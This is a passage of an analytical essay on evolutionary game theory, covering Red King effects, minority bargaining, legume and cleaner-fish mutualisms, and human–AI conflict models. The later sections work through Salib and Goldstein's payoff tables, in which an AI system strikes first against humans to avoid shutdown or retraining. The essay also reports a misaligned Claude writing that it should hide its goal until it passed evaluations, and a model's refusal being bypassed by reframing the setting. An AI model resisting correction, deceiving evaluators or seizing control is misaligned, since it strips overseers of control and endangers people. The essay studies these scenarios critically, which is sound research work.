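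Bergstrom and Lachmann's game has a similar tipping point. When an aggressive agent meets an accommodating one, the aggressive agent gets 2 and the accommodating one gets 1. Two aggressive agents get nothing, and two accommodating agents get k each. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) restate the result: the slower population has the advantage if k is above 1, and the faster one if k is below 1. The tipping point is at one third aggressive agents when k = 1.5 and at 60% when k = 0.5. They call the relationship a true mutualism only when k is below 1, because only then do both sides prefer either stable outcome to mutual accommodation. By that standard, the original effect, in which the slower population has the advantage, occurs outside true mutualisms.

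Many mutualisms also involve more than two individuals. A butterfly larva, for example, feeds several ants that protect it. Gokhale and Traulsen extended the model to groups in which one generous member is enough to produce the benefit and generous members share the cost. The share of generous agents in the unstable mix falls from 67% with two players to 6% with 20, because an agent in a larger group can usually rely on someone else to be generous. When one species evolved eight times as slowly as the other, most starting points favoured the slower species in the two-player game but the faster one in the 20-player game.

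Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, gave cooperators a reward that depended on how many of them there were. In their multiplayer game, the faster species did better without the reward, but a large enough reward shifted the advantage back to the slower species. Unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could also change which species did better. These additions make the model more realistic but less useful for prediction, since a biologist who doesn't know the payoffs and group sizes can't tell which species should do better.

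Which population does better also depends on how long they evolve. Under the replicator equations, the populations stay at the first stable outcome they reach, but in finite populations chance and mutation occasionally move them to the other stable outcome. Veller and colleagues simulated two populations of 50. At k = 1.5, the population under weaker selection, meaning that payoffs had less influence on its reproduction, did better after 50 generations and worse after 50,000. At k = 0.5, the reverse happened.

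The two populations leave a stable outcome only if one of them changes in a direction that selection opposes, which happens more easily when selection is weak. At k = 1.5, the easier change is for the aggressive population to become accommodating, which lowers its payoff from 2 to 1.5, so weak selection makes a population more likely to lose a good position. At k = 0.5, the easier change is for the accommodating population to become aggressive, which temporarily lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, so weak selection helps a population escape a bad position.

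Small differences in selection strength can have large effects in the long run. With 100 agents in each population and k = 1.5, Veller and colleagues raised one side's selection strength from 0.15 to 0.16. The ratio of time spent in that side's preferred outcome to time spent in the other rose by 35%. Generation time and mutation rate, perhaps the most obvious meanings of "slow", made almost no difference. In large populations under strong selection, though, a switch between outcomes takes so long that only the short-run result matters.

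### Groups of unequal size and power

In *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, Bruner (2017) applied the effect to human groups that differ only in size. Two agents divide 10 units, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, neither gets anything. Agents can demand different amounts from each group, and they copy successful members of their own group.

When the groups were equal in size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in an even split between them, and each group got the larger share in half of the rest. When the minority made up 1% of the population, the majority got 6 and the minority 4 in about 62% of simulations, and the reverse happened in less than 7%. Bruner attributes this to how often the groups meet. Most of a minority member's partners belong to the majority, so its success depends mainly on how it deals with them. A majority member rarely meets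 the minority and has little reason to adapt to it. The minority therefore adapts faster, usually by making the safe demand of 4, and the majority then learns to demand 6, even without prejudice or any difference in ability.

In Bruner's model, members of the minority meet outsiders more often than members of the majority do, even if both groups keep more to themselves. If the minority is 20% of the population and agents meet at random, 80% of its meetings are with outsiders, compared with 20% for the majority. If both groups cut their outside meetings by a fifth, the figures become 64% and 16%, so the minority still meets outsiders four times as often.

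Fast learners give way because a low demand is a good reply to a partner whose behaviour is still random. If a partner is equally likely to demand 4, 5 or 6, a demand of 4 earns 4 on average, a demand of 5 earns 3.3 and a demand of 6 earns 2. But if the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, a demand of 2 earns 2 and a demand of 8 earns 2.7, so fast learners do better with the high demand than the low one. O'Connor's simulations fit this calculation. The majority gained when the low demand was 3 or more, and the minority gained slightly when it was 1 or 2.

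O'Connor also found that risk aversion and initial suspicion of outsiders strengthen the majority's advantage. Risk aversion makes a small but certain amount more attractive. Under initial suspicion, agents that have never met an outsider demand the high amount. With a low demand of 3 and a majority of 90%, the majority got the larger share in 20% of simulations without suspicion and in about 85% with the most suspicion. The minority quickly learned to accommodate the majority's aggressive demands, whereas the majority hardly responded to the minority's.

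Bruner found no effect with agents that choose the best reply to what others have been doing, while O'Connor found a strong one. The results differ because the agents have different information. Bruner's agents respond to the behaviour of the whole population, and the same fraction of each group updates at every step. O'Connor's agents remember only their own encounters, so minority members learn about outsiders sooner. This suggests that the design of memory could decide the result for software agents. If each group pooled its observations in a shared log, the minority would no longer learn faster, because each meeting between the groups would add one observation to each log.

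In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (2019), Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested the prediction on people, in 14 trials with a total of 112 participants. The participants bargained repeatedly for real money in groups that differed only in size. Minority members earned less on average, and the gap emerged as the participants learned. This is direct evidence that the effect can occur in people, though 14 trials are few and the laboratory removed the history and prejudice that shape bargaining between real groups. For harsher conflicts, the only evidence comes from simulation. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) reports that in a coercive game, majorities gain when conflict is costly and minorities gain when it isn't. The Hawk-Dove calculation would lead us to expect this if the smaller group adapts faster.

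Groups can also differ in power. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions* (Helbing and Johansson, 2009) uses one number for a population's relative size or power, and lets agents interact with members of both populations. The populations disagree about which of two behaviours is cooperative. For example, writing results to a shared cache might save work for Blue's agents but slow down Gold's.

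Suppose Blue has 80% of the power and the payoffs are those of the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 40 and an injury cost of 100. Helbing and Johansson's formulas give a stable state in which 75% of Blue's agents and none of Gold's do what Blue considers cooperative. Weighted by power, these shares average 60%, which is also the share of Doves in a single population.

The average can hide a sudden change in the weaker population. All of Gold's agents follow the behaviour that Blue prefers at an injury cost of 78, but none do at 82. Blue's agents shift in the opposite direction, so the weighted average moves only from 49% to 51%, and a simulation that recorded only the overall rate of cooperation would miss the change. Helbing and Johansson liken this kind of change to a revolution.

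### Evidence from legumes and cleaner fish

Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in small root growths known as nodules. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. Converting nitrogen uses energy, and several strains can live on one plant, so a strain that converted none should outgrow the others. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether plants prevent this by penalising unproductive bacteria.

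Kiers and colleagues took a strain of bacteria that normally cooperates and replaced the air around it with a mixture of argon and oxygen. This cut nitrogen production to 1% of normal, according to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*. They did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system and to single nodules. In the half-root test, both halves belong to the same plant, so a general shortage of nitrogen can't explain a difference between them. As Milius reported in *Science News*, the bacteria that could not produce nitrogen reproduced only half as well as the others, and the plants seemed to reduce the oxygen supply to those bacteria. At that rate, a strain that stopped producing nitrogen would outreproduce a cooperating one only if the energy it saved more than doubled its reproduction.

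In *Economic Contract Theory Tests Models of Mutualism* (2010), Glen Weyl and colleagues offered an explanation that doesn't rely on punishment. If a plant's growth and its bacteria's growth depend on each other, bacteria that fail to help the plant will do worse too. For example, a plant might send fewer resources to any part that yields little, whatever the cause. They call this partner fidelity feedback and argue that it fits the published data on legumes better than costly punishment, which is unlikely to evolve from scratch in their model.

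The argon experiment can't settle this dispute by itself, because the bacteria were not cheating and the plants would respond to a lack of nitrogen under either explanation. The distinction matters for modelling because punishment that harms the punisher has the same problem as tit for tat, where a patient player would rather not retaliate. A plant that saves resources by neglecting a nodule that supplies no nitrogen doesn't have this problem. Modellers who cite legumes as proof that punishment sustains cooperation therefore claim more than Kiers and colleagues' result supports.

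Either way, unproductive strains still exist. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a conference abstract, points out that different strains often share a nodule in wild lupines. A poor strain may then benefit from a better neighbour, much as one Gold agent can shift part of Blue's retaliation onto the rest of its society. Soybeans partly reduced their support when nitrogen production was intermediate. This suggests that plants respond by degrees, which fits Weyl and colleagues' account but doesn't rule out punishment.

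The cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, called its clients, but prefers to eat their mucus, which counts as cheating. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested whether clients judge cleaners by how they treat other clients. Clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behaviour they didn't know. In a second experiment, cleaners learned to feed more cooperatively when the set-up imitated the effect of clients watching them.

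These cleaners changed their behaviour within their own lifetimes, so selection on fixed strategies can't explain the change. The same fish can cheat or cooperate depending on the situation, so a model with only "cheat" and "cooperate" would misdescribe them. A better model would include a strategy such as "cooperate when watched" and specify who can see each meeting. Bshary and Grutter's result also supports the idea behind Kandori's labels, that reputation can sustain cooperation between parties that may not meet again.

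Neither study tested the Red King effect, because neither varied how fast one side adapts. Gao and colleagues mention lichens as a mutualism in which the slower species dominates, and fungi living in grasses as one in which the faster species does. These examples show that both patterns occur, but the species also differ in size, payoffs and number of partners. A proper test would vary the speed of adaptation and hold the rest constant, which is much easier with programs than with living species.

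### How populations of AI systems differ from species

The replicator equations assume that strategies are heritable, that selection changes their shares gradually, and that payoffs stay the same while this happens. Some populations of AI systems satisfy all three assumptions. If a developer runs many variants of a trading program, copies those that earn most and deletes the rest a few at a time, the equations should describe the result well. They can also describe learning programs that nobody copies because, as Bruner notes, the replicator dynamic is formally equivalent to some models of imitation and of individual learning from rewards.

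Programs with fixed rules pass on their strategies more reliably than any species does, because a copy runs the same code. A copy of a language-model agent has the same model, but the model is only part of the agent's strategy. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-5 Mini attacked in some games and stayed peaceful in others under the same instructions. An agent's prompt and memory can also change its behaviour, so two copies with different histories may act like different types. Before treating "Hawk" as a heritable strategy, a researcher would have to show that copies of an agent that plays Hawk keep playing it.

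Selection also needs differences between individuals, which a society of agents may lack, unlike a species, because its agents may all run the same model. If that model tends to play Hawk, the society starts with nearly 100% Hawks, so we can't assume that all starting points are equally likely. The Red King effect depends on the starting point, so the choice of model could matter more than how fast either society adapts.

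The assumption of gradual change fails whenever a developer updates all agents at once. Suppose 95% of Blue's agents and 5% of Gold's are Hawks. Selection alone would push Blue further towards Hawk. But if an update cuts Blue's share to 3% while Gold's stays at 5%, and both societies then adapt equally fast, Gold becomes the society of Hawks. Natural populations can also suffer sudden shocks, but these don't usually replace every member's strategy at once.

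Payoffs are never perfectly stable in nature, and they may be less stable for software. The operator of a cluster can change the price of computing time or the penalty for a failed job mid-run. If the injury cost fell from 100 to 60 with the prize still at 40, the threshold would rise from 40% to 67% Hawks, and the advantage would pass from the slower society to the faster one. Operators may also change the rules in response to how the agents behave, and a complete model must then include the operator as a player.

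The two-population model also assumes that neither population copies the other. Soybeans don't ordinarily inherit genes from bacteria, but Blue can adopt Gold's model or imitate its most successful agents. If agents can copy each other across societies as easily as within them, and don't behave differently depending on which society they belong to, Blue and Gold are effectively one population. They should settle at 40% Hawks in each, with some fighting, instead of dividing into a society of Hawks and a society of Doves. Two companies that buy agents from the same supplier may be closer to this case than to two species.

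Speed is also harder to define for AI systems. A developer might update a model only twice a year, which would make it slow in the evolutionary sense, but an agent running on that model can lower its demand seconds after reading a threat. The Red King advantage comes from not changing while the other side adjusts, so an infrequently updated system would have it only if its agents also kept their demands fixed between updates.

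## Setting the payoffs: the case of humans and AI systems

In the Blue and Gold examples, most payoffs followed from the rules of the cluster. Nobody can calculate the payoffs of a war between humans and AI systems this way, because no such war has happened. A modeller has to choose the numbers, and that choice can determine the conclusion before anyone solves the game or runs a simulation.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) present the best-developed model of conflict between humans and AI systems in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems that do most valuable work at least as well as people, plan strategically and pursue some goals that humans don't share. They focus on moderately powerful systems, which would have some chance of defeating or escaping human control but would run a real risk by trying.

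### Attack or ignore

Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. The AI system attacks by permanently ending humans' ability to pursue their own goals. The AI system's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

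These are the payoffs of the flooding game multiplied by 1,000, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein trace this result to property law. An AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it with the backing of courts and police. The company also has good reason to do so, because a system whose goals overlap 40% with the company's is worth less to it than a replacement with an 80% overlap. A system that reasons strategically will foresee this and try to strike first. Threatening to punish the system wouldn't deter it, because it already expects the worst that humans could do to it.

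The payoffs don't come from data. Salib and Goldstein say that only the relationship between the numbers matters, and they justify that relationship with four assumptions: an attacker can gain the other side's resources, attacks involve losses, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one. These assumptions are reasonable, but they don't imply a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking a peaceful opponent would have to yield a higher payoff than peace (5,000 against 3,000), and the assumptions leave open whether the gains from an attack exceed the losses.

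### Turning the dilemma into a stag hunt

Suppose that an attack on a peaceful opponent pays 2,500 instead of 5,000, and that every other payoff stays the same.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 2,500, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 2,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The game is now a stag hunt, so both peace and mutual attack are equilibria. The change happens when this payoff falls below 3,000. How much trust peace then requires depends on how far it falls:

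| Payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent | Game | How likely the other side must be to stay peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Prisoner's dilemma | No chance is high enough |
| 2,900 | Stag hunt | More than 91% |
| 2,500 | Stag hunt | More than 67% |
| 2,000 | Stag hunt | More than 50% |

This payoff stands for how well the winner could manage without the loser. For an AI system, it depends on whether the system could run power stations, repair servers and make chips without people. For humans, it depends on how much they rely on the system and how easily they could replace it with one they trust more.

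The payoff has to fall for both sides. If it falls to 2,500 for the AI system but stays at 5,000 for humans, humans still do better by attacking, no matter what the system does. The system can foresee this, so it attacks as well.

Salib and Goldstein point out that even an unreliable off switch would make an AI attack less attractive. If the switch left an attacking system with nothing, a 40% chance of it working would cut the system's expected payoff from 5,000 to 3,000. But a switch also makes it easier for humans to attack, so it does nothing to remove their incentive to do so.

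If mutual attack left each side with −1,000 instead of 1,000, the game would be Hawk-Dove. That payoff would represent a war so destructive that each side would rather lose without fighting.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other modellers could choose a stag hunt or Hawk-Dove. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely used to model situations without a common authority, and because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That difficulty is a good reason to test a remedy on it, but it isn't evidence that humans and AI systems will face a prisoner's dilemma.

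### A right not to be harmed

Could a change in the law prevent the conflict? One option is to give AI systems a bare right not to be harmed, for example a right against deletion or forced retraining. Humans could still make a system work for them almost all the time. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the human attack with exploitation, and let the AI system either attack or obey:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
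|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is now for humans to exploit the AI system and for the system to obey, which is better for both than war. Oddly, if humans became kinder and left the system alone, it would gain by attacking them.

Salib and Goldstein object that this peace depends on the exact numbers. If the original 5,000 had been 3,999, the default game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the right would no longer produce peace. The AI system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to attack, and humans need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation to leaving the system alone, so 3,999 is not enough for both.

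But this rules out only equilibria in which each side always makes the same choice, and there is another in which both sides randomise. If the right is worth 1,001 to the AI system, the system attacks in 0.2% of cases. The rate rises to 9% if the right is worth 1,100 and to 33% if it is worth 1,500, so a more generous right leads to more attacks. A bare right could therefore prevent most conflict even with these payoffs, but only if humans set its value very precisely.

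A better objection is that the AI system might not believe humans would keep their word. Every benefit a bare right gives the system is a loss to humans, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw the right. If the system expects them to, the game reverts to the original dilemma.

### Rights to trade

As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein favour giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, rights that corporations already have. Humans and AI systems couldn't just sign a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time.

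Without enforcement, each deal would be a small prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, since a buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying. With enforcement, a party gets 3 by keeping its promise and only 2 by breaking it. The AI system also needs property rights, because otherwise anyone could take what it earned. If it couldn't sue for harm, humans could use threats to dictate the terms of a deal.

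A single trade brings each side 3, which is tiny compared with the 5,000 from an attack. But an attack ends the game, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Trade has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt. Because mutual attack is still an equilibrium, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up value they could have taken by force, which would credibly signal that they meant to cooperate.

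#### How much trade is enough

The figure of 1,667 trades ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades, but if the discounting is steep enough, no number of trades is enough. If each trade is worth δ times the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, for example, endless trade is worth 3,000.

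The result therefore depends on how much the two sides trade in each period. If each side values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, each does better by keeping the peace only if a year of trade is worth more than 250, or 5% of the 5,000 that an attack would win. Neither the 3 nor the 5,000 is an estimate, so we can't use the model to judge whether real trade would reach that level.

Trade worth just over 5,000 in total isn't enough either, because each side also has to trust the other. If trade is worth 5,500, a side should trade only if it thinks there is more than a 67% chance that the other will too, while at 6,000 a 50% chance is enough.

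The model also assumes that an attacker's total payoff is the same however much it has already earned from trade. The paper's appendix shows how much this assumption matters with an example of three rounds, in which each trade is worth 4 and an attack on a trading partner is worth 10. After two trades, a side ends with 12 if it trades again and with 10 if it attacks. But if an attacker could keep the 8 it had already earned, it would end with 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round, and by backward induction they would attack in the first round too.

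The same correction matters when trade has no fixed end. If attackers keep their earlier profits, only the prospect of future trade discourages an attack, so a long history of profitable trade offers no protection once one side expects to gain little more from it.

#### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Trade can last only if AI systems continue to want something from people. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems might, even if they were better than people at every task. Similarly, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant takes twice as long.

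An AI system that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time for something more valuable. But if it was short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them die. Whether trade prevents conflict could therefore depend on which resource is scarce.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This is decent evidence that trade generally reduces conflict, but none of it comes from cases where one trading partner might soon stop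 needing the other.

### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

In Salib and Goldstein's game, the two sides can't negotiate over how to divide resources. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model, in which they can. He argues that the usual obstacles to a deal may be worse between humans and AI systems than between states.

One obstacle is disagreement about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice test can't be used to infer an AI system's chance of winning a war. Biological weapons may be useless against software, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. This makes the outcome hard to predict, but both sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. Goldstein therefore adds that humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that both have reason to bluff.

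The more destructive a war would be, the more the two sides must disagree about their chances of winning before a deal becomes impossible. In Goldstein's example, war destroys 20% of the resources, so a deal is impossible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%, for instance if each estimates 63%. Goldstein expects many humans to see AI systems as obedient tools and to treat victory as certain. If they do, a deal is impossible once the AI system puts its own chance above 25%. But if both sides expected a war to destroy more than half of the resources, they could find a deal even if each was certain of victory.

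A developer can test the same model thousands of times, which gives humans one advantage that states lack, but the tests may mislead. Salib and Goldstein describe a study in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned version of its model Claude. During testing, the model wrote that it should hide its real goal until it had passed every evaluation.

The other main obstacle Goldstein describes is the commitment problem when one side is growing stronger. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may increasingly speed up their own development. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because they leave no time for gradual concessions. Some deals would also shift power. An off switch would weaken an AI system, and a right to improve itself would strengthen it, so the two sides might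 find no stable compromise on either.

#### Limiting a war

Even after a war has started, both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein models this choice as a stag hunt:

| | Total war | Limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

With these payoffs, each side should limit the war if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. States have managed this with the help of focal points, which are limits so obvious that each side expects the other to recognise them, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas.

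Many focal points work because the two sides are alike. A state may spare its enemy's cities so that the enemy will spare its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster of similar value.

His proposals also depend on a single payoff. If total war against a restrained opponent had a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would then choose total war even if it was sure that the other would hold back, so focal points would be useless. The payoff could be that high if a surprise attack was enough to win the war.

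### Who the players are and what they want

Both papers mostly treat humans as one player and AI systems as another. Salib and Goldstein defend this as standard practice in models of war. They add that copies of an AI system with identical goals might act as a single player if they could coordinate, and that the first system to match human abilities might discourage investment in rivals.

The assumption is hard to defend when applied to humans. On Salib and Goldstein's own account, a company that shuts down an AI system gets most of the benefit, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. Like the Blue ruler in the token game, the company might attack even if humanity as a whole would do better to leave the system alone. Lowering humanity's payoff from an attack might therefore not stop the company.

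It is also uncertain whether AI systems would act as one player, since copies of one model may behave differently and rival companies may develop comparable systems at the same time. Goldstein argues that the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the agents, but in the token game, treating each society as one player reversed the prediction. Some of Goldstein's own proposals also rely on the structure of the agents, such as making AI systems think in very different ways so that they find it harder to act together.

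The tables also assume that an AI system ranks the outcomes consistently. GPT-5 Mini's inconsistent choices in Chupilkin's experiment suggest that a single set of payoffs may not describe such a model well. Salib and Goldstein reply that their argument needs no theory of AI minds, because only behaviour matters and people can observe it. But people can't observe how a system would respond to a real chance of taking control until it has one.

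The payoffs also depend on the kind of goal the AI system has. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. It can never have enough computing power, so it would gain from seizing everything. A system with a limited goal, such as finishing one project, might already have all it needs. Attacking a peaceful opponent would then bring it only losses and risks, so its payoff would be lower than under peace. But it would also have little reason to keep trading.

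Goldstein answers that more power helps an AI system whatever its goals, with few exceptions, so conflict could arise under almost any of them. This is plausible for ambitious goals but less so for modest ones, so the payoff from an attack depends partly on the goals developers give their systems.

### When one side keeps growing stronger

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade can't restrain an AI system powerful enough to win with almost no losses and with nothing to gain from people. They think a system would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. But humans may attack before then because they expect that point to come.

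Suppose humans value next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and each year there is a 10% chance that the AI system becomes unbeatable and takes everything. Trade would then have to bring humans more than 725 a year to make peace worthwhile, compared with 250 without that risk. If both sides knew exactly when the system would become unbeatable, trade would have a known last round and cooperation would unravel.

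Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to trade avoid this problem because trade benefits both sides, whereas a struggle over shifting power is zero-sum. But in the two-period bargaining example, a shift in power caused a fight even though some deals would have left both sides better off. Trade helps only if its benefits outweigh what the weakening side expects to lose. Goldstein's own paper treats power shifts as one of the main causes of a possible war and recommends limiting how fast AI systems improve.

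Salib and Goldstein also propose legal limits. An AI system with property and contracts has something to lose, so courts could fine it or ban it from certain deals. The law could then forbid it to buy weapons, or to improve its own abilities without human oversight. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely and any broad right to privacy, since secrecy would make their strength harder to judge. These limits could slow a shift in power, but only while courts can still enforce them against AI systems.

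The rights could also speed up the shift, because a system that can earn money can buy computing power. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this could turn a moderately powerful system into an unbeatable one and make an eventual war more damaging to humans. They still expect the rights to reduce the overall danger. In their model, conflict is practically certain without the rights, so granting them can at worst delay it. That certainty comes from the figure of 5,000 in their first table. If the figure were 2,500, peace would be possible without the rights, and granting them could lead to a war that would not otherwise happen.

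## Choosing the agents: fixed rules, learning programs or language models

Two simulations with the same players, game and payoffs can produce opposite results if their agents make decisions by different methods. A researcher can write the agents' rules by hand, have a program learn its own, or leave each decision to a language model.

Fixed rules make causes easy to trace. If Blue and Gold both play tit for tat and their peace breaks down, a researcher can find the round in which it happened, change one line of the rule and run the simulation again. But the agents can use only the strategies that the researcher wrote. Learning programs can find new ones. In Knight and colleagues' rerun of Axelrod's tournament, strategies trained by algorithms took most of the top places. Learning programs are also the natural choice for predicting the behavior of software that learns in use, such as pricing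 programs. However, a learned strategy can be hard to interpret and may work only against the opponents it learned from.

Language-model agents can negotiate in words and play a new game without further training, but they also bring habits from their original training. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive strategies in a story about academics who could share or hide their findings, and the model often refused. Changing the setting to commercial engineering solved the problem, although the underlying game was the same.

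Super-additive cooperation is the hypothesis that repeated interactions and competition between groups together sustain cooperation that neither sustains alone. Researchers have tested it with evolving strategies, people and language models, so it is a good case for comparing agents.

### Strategies that nobody wrote

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) let strategies evolve through mutation and selection. In their game, two players each have 1 unit. The first gives any part of it to the second, who receives double that amount, and the second then does the same with their own unit. If both give their whole unit, each ends with 2 units instead of 1.

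A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's last gift. An escalating player gives more than its partner last gave, up to the maximum, and a de-escalating player gives less. An ambiguous player responds to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones.

The simulated agents lived in groups of 24 under three sets of conditions. In the first, pairs within a group met repeatedly and groups didn't compete. In the second, groups competed but every pair met only once. In the third, pairs within a group met repeatedly and groups competed.

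#### Why repetition failed

With repetition alone, generous escalating players often took over at first, but cooperation then collapsed. Efferson and colleagues traced the collapse to random drift in how players would answer a small gift. When all players give everything, nobody receives a small gift, so selection has little effect on those answers.

This drift is dangerous because it can make giving less profitable for a player than giving the full unit. Suppose that in a long match one player starts giving 0.2 less than its full unit. Because gifts are doubled, if its partner responds by giving 0.1 less, the first player saves 0.2 and loses 0.2. If the partner gives only 0.06 less, the first player loses 0.12 and comes out 0.08 ahead. A population can drift from the firmer reply to the softer one without any visible change in behaviour, because nobody is giving less yet. In the simulations,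 ambiguous players then invaded, and de-escalating players soon replaced them. Raising the number of meetings per pair from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

Whether cooperation collapsed depended on which strategies could arise. Cooperation lasted under many conditions when two numbers described a strategy, which ruled out ambiguous players, but never lasted when three numbers made them possible. A researcher who wrote a list of fixed rules could easily have left out ambiguous players, since they never stay common for long, and would then have concluded that repeating the game was enough to sustain cooperation.

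#### Adding competition

Competition between groups also failed to sustain cooperation by itself, except in the narrow case where few agents migrated, the richer group was very likely to win, and migration happened before the game was played. Agents who moved after playing took their gains from cooperation with them, which left a cooperative group with less to compete with. Efferson and colleagues conclude that judging whether group selection mattered among early humans requires knowing which groups fought each other and who died, as well as how often they fought and how many died. This also applies to Choi and Bowles's model, because the case for its plausibility rests largely on the number of war deaths.

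With both mechanisms, cooperation within groups evolved under a wide range of conditions. Competition favoured groups in which generous escalation survived, even though only 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups. Agents came to give generously and escalate within their own group, but to give little and de-escalate with outsiders.

Efferson and colleagues compared these predictions with the behaviour of people from two groups in Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, who played the game once with a partner from their own group or the other. First movers gave more to partners from their own group. Second movers escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, a pattern that only the combined model reliably predicted. This is a fairly demanding test, because the model had to predict both the opening gifts and the replies. But it involved only one pair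 of groups, and people could also learn such behaviour from local custom, so it is weaker evidence about how the behaviour evolved.

Competition between groups can increase cooperation without repeated interaction when people already have the motives to respond to it. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which competition greatly increased cooperation within groups even though the groups changed every round. This is consistent with Efferson and colleagues' model because the model concerns which strategies evolve over generations, while the experiment shows how people respond when competition brings their own interests closer to their group's.

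### The same hypothesis with language models

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested the hypothesis with three small open models, Qwen3, Phi4 and Cogito. They ran five tournaments per model under each condition, each with six agents running on the same model. The agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, could leave a match early, and reviewed their plans every five rounds. The prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b" so that words such as "cooperate" wouldn't influence the agents' choices.

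The repeated condition had no teams, and every agent played every other agent. In the team condition, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. The combined condition kept the teams, but every agent played both teammates and rivals. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| | Repeated | Teams | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3** | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
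| **Phi4** | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| **Cogito** | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, as the hypothesis predicts, but Cogito cooperated most in the team condition. Cogito was worse at answering questions about its opponents, so Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well.

Even the results for Qwen3 and Phi4 are weak evidence for super-additive cooperation, because the conditions differed in the agents' goals as well as their matches. Tonini and Galke told agents in the repeated condition to aim for the highest personal score, those in the team condition to aim for the highest group score, and those in the combined condition to aim for both. When two teammates play each other, their points are added to the same group score. Mutual cooperation adds 6 points, one defection adds 5 and mutual defection adds 2. An agent aiming for the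 highest group score should therefore cooperate whatever its teammate does. The group goal removes the dilemma between teammates, so their cooperation may show only that the model followed its instructions.

The conditions also differed in who played whom. Teammates never played each other in the team condition, but they accounted for 6 of the 15 matches in the combined one. If all matches were equally long and Phi4 agents cooperated with rivals 13% of the time in both conditions, cooperating with teammates 88% of the time would be enough to raise the average to 43%. Tonini and Galke report that the increase came mainly from matches between teammates. Their team condition also differs from Efferson and colleagues' model of competition alone, in which agents also played members of their own group and every game was a single round.

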